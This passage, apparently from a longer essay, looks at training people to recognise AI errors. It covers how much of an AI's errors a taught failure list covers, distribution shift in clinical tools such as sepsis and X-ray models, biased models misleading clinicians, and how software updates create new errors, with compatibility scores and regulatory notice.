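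The cut-off also affects how much of a model's error the list covers. Suppose a model gets 30 problems wrong and 60 right on one skill, and those 30 are a tenth of all its errors. If a better model makes a third as many errors on every skill, it gets 10 wrong and 80 right on this one. The skill still accounts for a tenth of all errors, but its error ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so it drops off the list. This effect may explain part of the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, even if GPT-4o's errors cluster just as much.

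Both models are long out of date, and current ones would do far better on school mathematics. There is some evidence that kinds of failure outlast particular models. When Potts and Sudhof replaced chatbot replies from 2024 with replies from three current frontier models, failures became much rarer, but their distribution over eight kinds seemed stable. These kinds are much broader than a mathematics skill, though, and their error ratios may all now be too low to justify a warning.

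Clinical trainers would probably want a lower cut-off. Stringham and colleagues suggest that an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may deserve attention in medical diagnosis. Bernstein and colleagues' figures imply an error rate of roughly 12% for a chest X-ray tool, so a group at this cut-off would have about twice the usual error rate. A lower cut-off puts more patterns on the list and raises its coverage, but it also gives readers more to remember and more unnecessary warnings. At a ratio of 0.33, the software is right in three out of four warned cases, so a reader who overrides it on every warning will do more harm than good unless she is much better than the software on those films.

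### Patterns that the software describes badly

A system's errors can follow a pattern that no one is able to find. Stringham and colleagues tested several automated methods on the mathematics problems and exam questions, where they knew which skills and subjects belonged on the list. A language model graded each method's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its grades agreed closely with a human judge's. The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25. A much simpler method, which gives a language model all the errors and asks what they have in common, came close to 4 in several tests. The best average for GPT-4o's single pattern was 3.67.

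A description graded 3 can still miss much of the pattern it is meant to describe. One method produced the description "requires addition of fractions" for a skill that also included subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, and the grader gave it a 3. A user who learned this description would be wary of the model when adding fractions but might still trust it when dividing them. Users therefore get less coverage from a list than the true patterns behind it would give, and less still if they forget some descriptions or fail to recognize a case that fits.

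### How coverage limits the errors people catch

Coverage can be combined with how well people catch errors. Let c be the coverage of a taught list, r(taught) the share of errors on the list that trained users catch, and r(untaught) the share of all other errors that they catch. Then

total detection = c × r(taught) + (1 − c) × r(untaught)

Suppose training raises users' detection rate to 90% for the listed failures and leaves it at 30% for the rest. The 30% is an assumption, somewhat below the 39% of software-missed cancers that the mammography readers still caught when they used the tool. With GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage of 0.376, users would catch 0.376 × 0.9 + 0.624 × 0.3, or about 53% of all failures. With GPT-4o's coverage of 0.112, they would catch 0.112 × 0.9 + 0.888 × 0.3, or about 37%. Users with no training would catch 30% in both cases.

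The table shows what happens to total detection when the assumptions change.

| Assumed effect of training | Listed errors caught | Other errors caught | Total at 37.6% coverage | Total at 11.2% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Helps with listed errors only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Perfect on listed errors | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Also helps a little with other errors | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
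| Makes people less alert to other errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

When the list covers only a small share of a system's errors, teaching it better achieves very little. Perfect recognition of the listed errors raises the total only from 0.37 to 0.38, whereas a small improvement on all the other errors raises it to 0.46. Trainers with a short list would therefore gain more from modest transfer to unlisted errors than from teaching the list perfectly.

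The last row shows the opposite danger, that people relax when a case matches no known pattern. At 11.2% coverage, training leaves people worse off than no training if their detection of unlisted errors falls from 30% to below about 22%. At 37.6% coverage, training cannot leave them worse off under these assumptions, because the listed errors they catch would alone bring total detection to 34%, above the 30% they would reach without training.

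### Lessons applied in the wrong place

Stringham and colleagues also tried the lessons on people. They recruited 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after a pilot in which only two of six crowdworkers had clearly understood the task. For each of 20 exam questions, participants chose to use the AI, not to use it, or to answer "uncertain". They then took lessons based on the descriptions from the 2023 study and repeated the 20 questions in a new order.

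Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The lessons therefore did teach people something, even though they had not improved exam scores in the 2023 study. Stringham and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a poor measure of such training, because a person can know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it.

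But the new measure gave participants a point for choosing the option that the lessons called for, so their scores show how well they had learned and applied the lessons, and do not directly show how often they would have caught a real mistake.

This matters most for five questions that matched none of the taught descriptions. In the results table, "accuracy at anticipating LLM failures" on these questions rose from 0.00 before the lessons to 0.63 after them. According to the appendix, 0.63 is how often people recognized that no description applied. That skill is useful, but the figure doesn't measure whether they could spot an error on these questions, so it doesn't show transfer to untaught failures. In the other 37% of cases, they mostly seem to have applied a lesson that did not fit.

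These five questions may also account for much of the overall improvement. They make up a quarter of the questions, so if they counted towards the total, their rise of 0.63 would by itself add about 16 percentage points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points among participants without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it.

Results on the other questions varied by subject. Scores rose in nine of the 14 subjects, and the taught descriptions named eight of those nine. The score on global facts questions rose from 0.13 to 0.87. Scores fell in four subjects that the descriptions didn't name, and the largest fall was in moral scenarios, which are questions about whether an action is wrong. Participants expected the AI to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on 3 afterwards, and the score dropped from 0.64 to 0.12.

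Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants overgeneralized. They had learned that the AI does well on sociology, and questions about morals can look like sociology, so they relied on it too much for those questions. Overgeneralizing also seems to have led to under-reliance in machine learning (0.50 to 0.08) and high-school statistics (0.50 to 0.31), where the expected answer was to use the AI. Participants had learned that it is bad at calculation and apparently concluded that it would fail on these subjects too.

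The lessons did transfer, but people applied them to cases that looked similar, whether or not the AI failed for the same reason. A radiologist who has learned that the software mistakes nipples for nodules might likewise dismiss its mark on a real nodule near a nipple. She would be less likely to do so if she also knew how to tell the two apart, for example by checking whether the other breast has a matching shadow.

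The moral-scenarios result is also the closest the study comes to testing an untaught failure. It resembles the last row of the table above, since people became less alert to a weakness that was not on their list. But the result is based on about 25 answers in one subject, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without taking the lessons. Both rounds also used the same questions, so by the second round participants had already thought about each one and written down their reasons. The study gives good evidence that people can learn a list of failures, but very little evidence about how they would respond to a failure that isn't on it.

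Coverage also depends on the test set. A figure such as 37.6% is a share of the errors on one fixed set of problems, and it can fall when the model is updated or given different problems.

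## Recognizing errors when the patients or the data change

An aging patient population, a new disease, or a changed scanner setting can cause a distribution shift, meaning that the data no longer resemble those the AI system was built on. The errors that clinicians studied in training may then no longer be the common ones, even though the software hasn't changed and their screens look the same.

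Accuracy usually falls on outside data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% did worse on such data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

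### One sepsis model in many hospitals

In 2018 the American software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In outside tests its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version in the background at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, as reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

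A change of patients does not explain all the poor results. Wong and colleagues also point to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to warn her. Different definitions of sepsis may account for some of the gap between Epic's tests and tests by others. But Wong and colleagues applied one definition at all four systems, and the model still did much better at some than at others.

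All four systems tuned Epic's second version, released in 2022, to their own past patients. Its AUCs were higher, between 0.82 and 0.92, but the same score still meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept using 37 as the cut-off would miss more sepsis cases than before. If she switched to 14, only 13% of the patients flagged would have sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. Longer stays at Michigan may partly explain this difference. The software scored a typical Michigan patient 93 times and a typical Emory patient 16 times, and each score is another chance of a false alarm.

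This doctor sees no new type of error at Michigan. Whatever she learned at Emory about the causes of false alarms could still help her, but her estimate of how often they happen would be wrong.

### Old errors that multiply and errors that are new

A system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in different groups of cases, weighted by how common each group is:

E = Σ p(g) × e(g)

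where p(g) is the share of cases that belong to group g and e(g) is the error rate within that group. A shift can change the shares, the error rates or both.

Suppose a chest X-ray tool is wrong on 40% of underexposed films and 10% of all others, and its users have learned to be wary of underexposed films. At first, 5% of films are underexposed. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 11.5%, and underexposed films account for 17% of the errors. The hospital then takes more X-rays at the bedside, and the share of underexposed films rises to 25%. The error rate rises to 17.5%, but underexposed films now account for 57% of the errors, so the users' training becomes more valuable without their having to learn anything new.

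Suppose that exposure stays as it was at first, but a fifth of the patients are children, and the tool is wrong on 30% of their films because it misreads the thymus. The overall error rate rises only to 15.2%, but the taught pattern's coverage falls to about 11%. The size of a drop in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether earlier training still helps.

Some errors occur because the correct diagnosis is not among the answers the software can give. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, describes a 2019 contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla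 and colleagues (2021) gave a skin-lesion classifier ordinary photographs of faces, and it classified every one as a vascular lesion. A dermatologist would reject that label but might well accept one that mistakes a rare disease for a common one.

In other cases, the same findings come to mean something different. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths and was trained on patients who fell ill before vaccines were available. It would dangerously overestimate the risk for vaccinated patients. These errors are at least in the same direction, so a single instruction could correct many of them once someone noticed them.

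A familiar type of error can also have a new cause. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* mentions a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. If a hospital with such a model replaced its scanner, the model might start missing fractures on films that look ordinary to a radiologist. Although she has seen missed fractures in training, a lesson such as "it misses fractures on rotated images" would not help her anticipate these errors, but a habit of searching every film herself would still work.

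### What people do with unfamiliar cases

Experiments on how people use AI advice under distribution shift date from about 2021. That year, Chiang and Yin studied covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran much larger experiments than the Berlin ones in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, with 1,296 crowdworkers on each of three tasks.

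The researchers created the shift by training each AI on only part of the data. In the bail task, the AI was trained on defendants aged 25 or over to predict whether they would break the terms of their release, and was also tested on younger defendants. The reoffending task used a similar split at age 26. In the third task, the AI was trained to identify which of five professions a person had from biographies of at least 281 characters, and was also tested on shorter ones. Each participant judged ten cases of the kind used in training and ten from outside that range.

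One of the six groups of participants worked entirely without AI. The other five first practised on five or six examples. For each example, they saw the AI's prediction and the features behind it, made their own prediction and then learned the right answer. Three of these five groups also saw the AI's predictions during the test. The table gives the accuracy of the people without AI and of the AI alone.

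| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Every group did worse on familiar cases than the AI would have done alone. People in the two legal tasks roughly matched the AI on unfamiliar cases, mostly because the AI did worse on those cases. No group did reliably better than the AI on any task.

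In the bail task, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognizing an AI's mistakes when the data are unfamiliar. However, the same difference appeared in the group that worked without AI, and those people could not have recognized mistakes in predictions they never saw. It seems more likely that people were less inclined to make the AI's errors on young defendants, even when working alone. In the reoffending task, the difference was reliable in three groups, two of which saw no AI predictions during the test.

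Displaying the AI's predictions had a clearer effect. On unfamiliar bail cases, all three groups that saw the predictions agreed with more of the wrong ones than the group without AI did. The mammography readers similarly lost sensitivity when they used the software.

In the profession task, people who saw the predictions were no better at resisting wrong ones when the biographies were short. One group agreed with the AI more often on short biographies than on long ones. Liu and colleagues think people may turn to the AI when a text is too short to judge confidently, although the group without AI was more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. Relying on the AI was still reasonable, since it was right on 76.6% of short biographies and people without it were right on 68.4%. An AI that is less accurate on unfamiliar cases may still be more accurate than its user, who would then make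 more mistakes by rejecting its advice whenever the data looked unusual.

Liu and colleagues chose practice examples that illustrated the features the AI used, not its failures, so the practice session was not error-exposure training. The crowdworkers also had much less knowledge to rely on than a radiologist has. They were right about bail 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Teaching people to expect unfamiliar data

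A trainer who cannot list future errors could try to teach users the general idea that AI is less reliable on cases unlike those it learned from. Users would then have to recognize such cases and trust the AI less only in those cases.

People seem to find it hard to switch between kinds of cases when correcting an AI, though they can apparently settle on a suitable amount of correction for one kind. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to correct an AI's predictions. The best correction was larger for unusual cases than for typical ones. Participants who saw both kinds made corrections that were too similar, and ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

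In a second experiment, warning people about each unusual case brought them 35% closer to the best prediction. Endorsing the AI on typical cases brought them 28% closer, and both messages together brought them 49% closer. If the two experiments are comparable, people who saw both messages were still somewhat further off than those who had only one sort of case to deal with. Software also identified the unusual cases for them, so the improvement shows that people can use that information when it is given to them, which is easier than recognizing unusual cases themselves.

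General knowledge about machine learning does not seem to be enough for people to recognize these errors. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people trusted wrong recommendations even if they knew a lot about machine learning, and even if the display indicated low confidence. Participants had this knowledge before the study, so a lesson aimed at distribution shift might help more. But it would have to teach people what an unfamiliar case looks like for their system. For the adult chest X-ray tool, the lesson could be "be careful with children", which any radiologist can apply. For the hip-fracture model, it would be "be careful with images from other scanners", which helps only if the reader knows where each image came from.

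Software can sometimes recognize unfamiliar images where people cannot. One of the methods that Park and colleagues tested measures how far a new image lies from the training images of each diagnosis:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the image, μ is the average of those numbers for one diagnosis, and Σ describes how much they vary. The distance is small if the image differs from the average only in ways that are common for that diagnosis. If the distance is large for every diagnosis, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data. Such methods identified unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most of the tests.

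Park and colleagues turned such measurements into a confidence score. In their user study, the score helped people act on high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones. This seems to conflict with *Misplaced Trust*, where signs of low confidence did not protect people. The two signals may differ, because a model can be very confident in its answer to an input unlike anything in its training data. Also, some of Park and colleagues' evidence is only what participants said they would be willing to do.

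Staff on a busy ward might also start to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Park and colleagues set the threshold for two of their methods so that about 5% of familiar inputs would trigger a warning. If one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those, only about one warning in six will be for an unfamiliar image.

### Errors tied to a group of patients

An AI can also fail systematically on one group of patients because of a flaw in its training data. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model that learns from their records may treat being female as a sign of low risk. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice this kind of bias. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners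 and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap of the X-ray areas that most influenced its rating. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

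The heatmaps did not undo the harm, even though they showed the bias. For the model biased by age, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which is related to a patient's age but not to pneumonia. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before it can help them.

A wrong prediction from such a model can look sensible in a single case, because an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. The bias becomes obvious only when the model rates pneumonia as likely in many old patients, including those whose lungs look clear. A clinician who sees a few such patients a week, among many others, is unlikely to compare the model's predictions across them.

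The participants had not trained on biased predictions. Training might make the heatmaps more useful, for example by showing clinicians several wrong diagnoses in which the highlighted area lay outside the lungs. That lesson could transfer to undiscovered biases, since the warning sign would be the same whichever group of patients the model misjudged. The lesson would not help if the misleading feature lay inside the lungs, or if the product came without heatmaps. Clinicians who recorded their own diagnosis first would have some protection in those cases too, because the participants lost the 11 points on judgments they could have made unaided.

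### How much one reader can notice

Even an alert clinician who learned the outcome of every case would need a long time to notice that a model had become less accurate. At MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital with a sepsis model, Wong and colleagues counted 1,850 sepsis cases among 103,818 patient visits in a little over a year. If the model normally caught 60% of cases and a shift reduced this to 40%, detecting the drop would take about 37 sepsis cases by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change). The hospital sees that many in about eight days. A doctor who handles 1,000 visits a year sees about 18 sepsis cases and would need two years. For a drop from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about a month and the doctor more than eight years.

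This arithmetic assumes that she keeps a tally. In practice she has only her memory, and a few striking errors could convince her that the model has deteriorated when it hasn't. Error-exposure training cannot remove this limit, which comes from the number of cases she sees.

Pooled monitoring requires someone to establish the right answer for a sample of cases at regular intervals, which *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* considers challenging in practice. For sepsis, software can apply a definition to the hospital's records, but for a subtle lung nodule the answer may take an expert panel or months of follow-up. Another approach is to watch for changes in the images themselves. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested this in simulations using 186,266 retinal photographs from 44,135 patients, and found effective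 tools for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It recommends trying these tools on past shifts from a real product before relying on them in live use.

An overall error rate can also hide a failure in a small group. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 10% to 50% in a group that makes up 2% of patients. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%, and a monitor that tracked only that rate would need about 8,900 patients to detect the change. A monitor that tracked the group separately would need about eight patients from it, who would turn up among the first 400 or so patients overall. But the hospital has to think of the group beforehand, and if it tracks hundreds of groups, some will set off alarms by chance. One way to find such groups, described in MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, is to take the models that did best in one setting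 and look for patients in a second setting on whom they mostly fail.

Clinicians often know the cause of a shift before it has produced enough errors for a monitor to detect. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a sudden change in hospitals' patients. Ward staff could see that change without statistics. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift* recommends that frontline staff report such changes to a committee, which can then review the AI formally. To recognize such changes, trainees need to know what kinds of patients and equipment the system's data came from. A radiographer who knows that can report a new scanner on the day it arrives, before the AI has misread any images from it.

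## What a model update does to learned error patterns

A software update can change an AI system's errors even when the patients and equipment stay the same. Developers usually release an update because the new version makes fewer errors overall, but users may still make more mistakes than before because they learned where the old version tended to fail and where they could trust it.

### The doctor and the readmission model

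*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She uses the predictions to decide who should join a costly support program. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may make the wrong decision for some elderly patients.

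A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The doctor's mental model of the boundary is her idea of where it runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this model as a function that takes the features of a case that the user can see and returns either "trust" or "don't trust". The software may use different features. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, while the software may have his latest test results. Errors that follow a clear rule in the software's data can therefore look random to her.

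Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version is right on 950 of them and the new one on 980. The 50 old errors all involve younger patients of a kind she has learned to double-check, and the 20 new errors all involve elderly patients. If she catches 90% of the errors she has learned to expect and 30% of the others, she misses 5 errors before the update and 14 after it. She would have to catch at least 75% of the new errors to do as well as before.

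An untrained doctor who catches 30% of all errors misses 35 before the update and 14 after. The update therefore helps the untrained doctor and harms the trained one, leaving them equally good at catching errors. The trained doctor also keeps double-checking the software's output for younger patients, although it no longer makes mistakes on them.

### What the compatibility score measures

Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned:

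C = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ is the new one. A is 1 if the version's recommendation for case x is appropriate and 0 if it isn't. The score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the new version is still right on 930 of the 950 patients, so the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. But the error pattern the doctor learned covers none of the new version's errors on the other 20.

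The paper says the score will be 0 if all the errors are new, but all the errors in the example are new and the formula does not give a score of 0. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) correctly states that the score is 0 only if the new version is wrong on every case the old one got right. Such a version could be right on at most 50 of the 1,000 patients.

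This update could not have scored below 0.98. The new version makes only 20 errors, so it is still right on at least 930 of the 950 cases the old version got right. If the old and new versions have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the score cannot fall below (a₁ + a₂ − 1) / a₁. Ötles and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for a related score. An update from one very accurate system to another will therefore always score well, even if what users learned about the old system's errors no longer helps them.

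Trained users need to know how many of the errors that remain are new. This share can be worked out from the score:

share of errors that are new = a₁ × (1 − C) / (1 − a₂)

The share of new errors is 100% for the readmission model, so the doctor's training covers none of the 20 remaining errors. If all 20 had been among the original 50, the share would have been 0 and her training would have covered all of them, yet the score would have been only slightly higher, at 1 instead of 0.98.

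### A game with an updated assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with an online game. Players sort objects on an assembly line with an AI assistant called Marvin, which labels each object as defective or not. A player who accepts the label gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. She can also click "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The true labels are random, so nobody can learn to judge the objects. Players can earn money only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as blue squares.

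The update experiment used 150 objects instead of the basic game's 100. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its accuracy rose to 85% at the 75th object. For one group of players, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group had a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group had an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

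Scores improved after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they fell below the level the researchers expected without any update, then recovered as players learned the new boundary. The researchers published the scores as a graph and did not state how large the drop was or how long players took to relearn.

The table shows average earnings per object for three ways of playing, assuming that Marvin's errors follow a strict rule and that, after the incompatible update, Marvin makes no errors on the objects players had learned to avoid.

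| Player's strategy | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.0 cents |
| Avoids the objects Marvin used to get wrong | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Avoids the objects Marvin now gets wrong | – | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

Under these assumptions, a player who keeps following her old pattern after an incompatible update earns less than one who never learned a pattern. She clicks "compute" on objects that Marvin now labels correctly and accepts its labels on all the objects it gets wrong. After a compatible update, following the old pattern costs her only 0.2 cents per object.

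The evidence is weaker because no group played on without an update. The researchers extrapolated the no-update line from an earlier experiment, assuming that players had nothing more to learn by the 75th object (Bansal, 2021, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*). In related experiments on the same platform, they hired 25 people per condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. If they did the same here, they probably also removed some slow learners, who would have suffered most from the update.

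*Beyond Accuracy* gives some idea of how fast people learn by tracing one player whose Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to avoid small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before the 45th object, by which point she had seen about nine errors if Marvin was wrong one time in five. With the new version, the readmission doctor would need to see about 450 patients to encounter nine errors, and would have to wait weeks to find out whether each prediction was right.

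Some error boundaries may be too irregular to relearn. In one version of the game, the AI, Marvin, was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't. The share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%, even after long practice. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the pattern, that share rose towards 100%.

The game probably exaggerates the danger for clinicians, because its players could not judge the objects themselves. Bansal notes that a mental model may be unnecessary when people can quickly check a recommendation. A radiologist who searches every mammogram herself depends less on a mental model, but one who has learned to search only where the software is weak is more like the players. The readmission doctor is probably in between, since she knows her patients but has no image that shows who will be readmitted.

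### How often updates introduce new errors

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary updates are compatible by training simple classifiers on 200 examples and then training replacements on 5,000. The classifiers predicted reoffending, unpaid loans or deaths in hospital. The replacements were all better at telling the two outcomes apart, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. One of the models of hospital deaths had the lowest score.

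Scores this low are possible only with inaccurate classifiers. If the replacement was at least as accurate as the original, a score of 0.40 means the original was right on at most 62.5% of cases. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is also larger than most updates to a working product would involve. The experiment shows that ordinary training does not protect old correct answers, but it doesn't show how many a typical clinical update would lose.

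Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. These models were released between 2023 and 2025 and are far weaker than today's best. A "negative flip" is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as 1 minus the compatibility score.

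Qwen 3 got 29.3% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly wrong on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 2.6%. But Qwen 3 made few errors on GSM8K, so these new errors made up roughly 38% of its errors there, compared with about 22% on MMLU-Pro. A user who had studied Qwen 2.5's errors would therefore find a larger share of unfamiliar errors on GSM8K, even though the update lost a smaller share of correct answers there.

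In each of the five updates within a model family, roughly a sixth to two-fifths of the updated model's errors on GSM8K were new. In the readmission example, by contrast, every error was new. Most of the updated models' errors were on problems the old models had also got wrong, so lessons about the old errors could still be useful. Sheng and Lu did not group the errors into patterns, though, and some of the new ones may resemble old ones on other problems.

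On multiple-choice questions, the answers that turned wrong after the update were mostly ones the old model had been unsure about. If so, users who had learned to be wary of such answers would be prepared for many of the new errors. The relationship was weaker in mathematics, and on some of the programming tests the old model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying which answers would turn wrong. Sheng and Lu also tried signals that compare the old and new versions, and found none that worked best for every task and update.

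They then simulated a safeguard that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three tests, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The gain was on a small set of programming problems, and the researchers chose the warning signals after seeing the results. The fallback recovers some answers that the new model gets wrong, but loses some that only the new model gets right.

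A system can lose correct answers even if its language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when developers replace a retriever, the component that finds documents for a system to draw on. It measures losses on individual queries, which an improved average can hide. A clinician who uses an AI system to search medical guidelines might not think of a new retriever as a new version of the AI, but what she had learned about its errors could still be out of date.

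### Penalizing new errors

Developers can reduce the number of new errors during training. A classifier normally learns by minimizing a loss, L, which is larger the more its predictions differ from the right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L(total) = L + λ × D

D is the new version's ordinary loss on cases the old version got right, and 0 on all other cases. The weight λ sets how much more a new error counts than an old one. If λ is 0, the developer is ignoring compatibility, and if it is 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double.

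On all three datasets, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but further gains brought larger losses, because a version that must stay right on almost everything its predecessor got right has less freedom to learn from new data. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, since the old version was less accurate and its confidence was less reliable.

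Ötles and colleagues tested two ways of updating a model that ranks intensive-care patients by their risk of dying in hospital. They looked at pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, that the old model had ranked correctly. An ordinary update ranked 94.7% of these pairs correctly. An update trained with a penalty for getting such pairs wrong ranked 96.6% correctly, so it made about a third fewer new errors. Its AUC was 0.009 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although the data do not rule out a fall of 0.03. The study did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with the penalty-trained model.

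Adding abilities can create a similar conflict. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn new categories. Its method protects correct answers on the old categories, but the classifier may then learn the new ones less well. A chest X-ray tool that looks for seven abnormalities could have this problem if its developer added an eighth.

A penalty that weights every case equally also protects correct answers that users never relied on. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if it is still right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to the kinds of cases each user usually handles. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by about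 300% for one user, but a few users ended up slightly worse off. The individual users in these experiments were students answering practice questions.

Error-exposure training might make such weighting easier. Clinicians who have all studied the same failures should roughly agree on where the software is safe, so a vendor could give extra weight to those cases without building a separate model for each user. No one appears to have tried this. Even a fully compatible update would leave some of the training out of date, because users would still distrust the software on cases it had since learned to handle.

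### What users learn about an update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes in advance by submitting a plan. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each.

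*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labeling and when a change still requires a new submission. A hospital may therefore receive a product update that regulators reviewed only as a plan, and its staff depend on the manufacturer to tell them what has changed.

A notice giving only the new overall accuracy could make matters worse. The readmission doctor would read that the system had improved from 95% to 98% and have even less reason to question its predictions for elderly patients. She needs to know which kinds of cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues warn that developers often cannot summarize such changes in terms people can understand. They also doubt that experts can take new training after every update.

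A simpler form of notice would be a list of recent cases on which the two versions disagree. The manufacturer or hospital could produce it by running both versions on the same patients, without waiting to learn who returned to hospital. In the readmission example, the versions would disagree on 70 of the 1,000 patients: the 50 whose predictions the update corrected and the 20 whose correct predictions it made wrong. The doctor would not know at first which version was right about each patient, but she would see 20 elderly patients on the list and could start checking the software's predictions for that group. Once the outcomes were known, the same cases could be used in repeated drills.

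## Better recognition or general distrust

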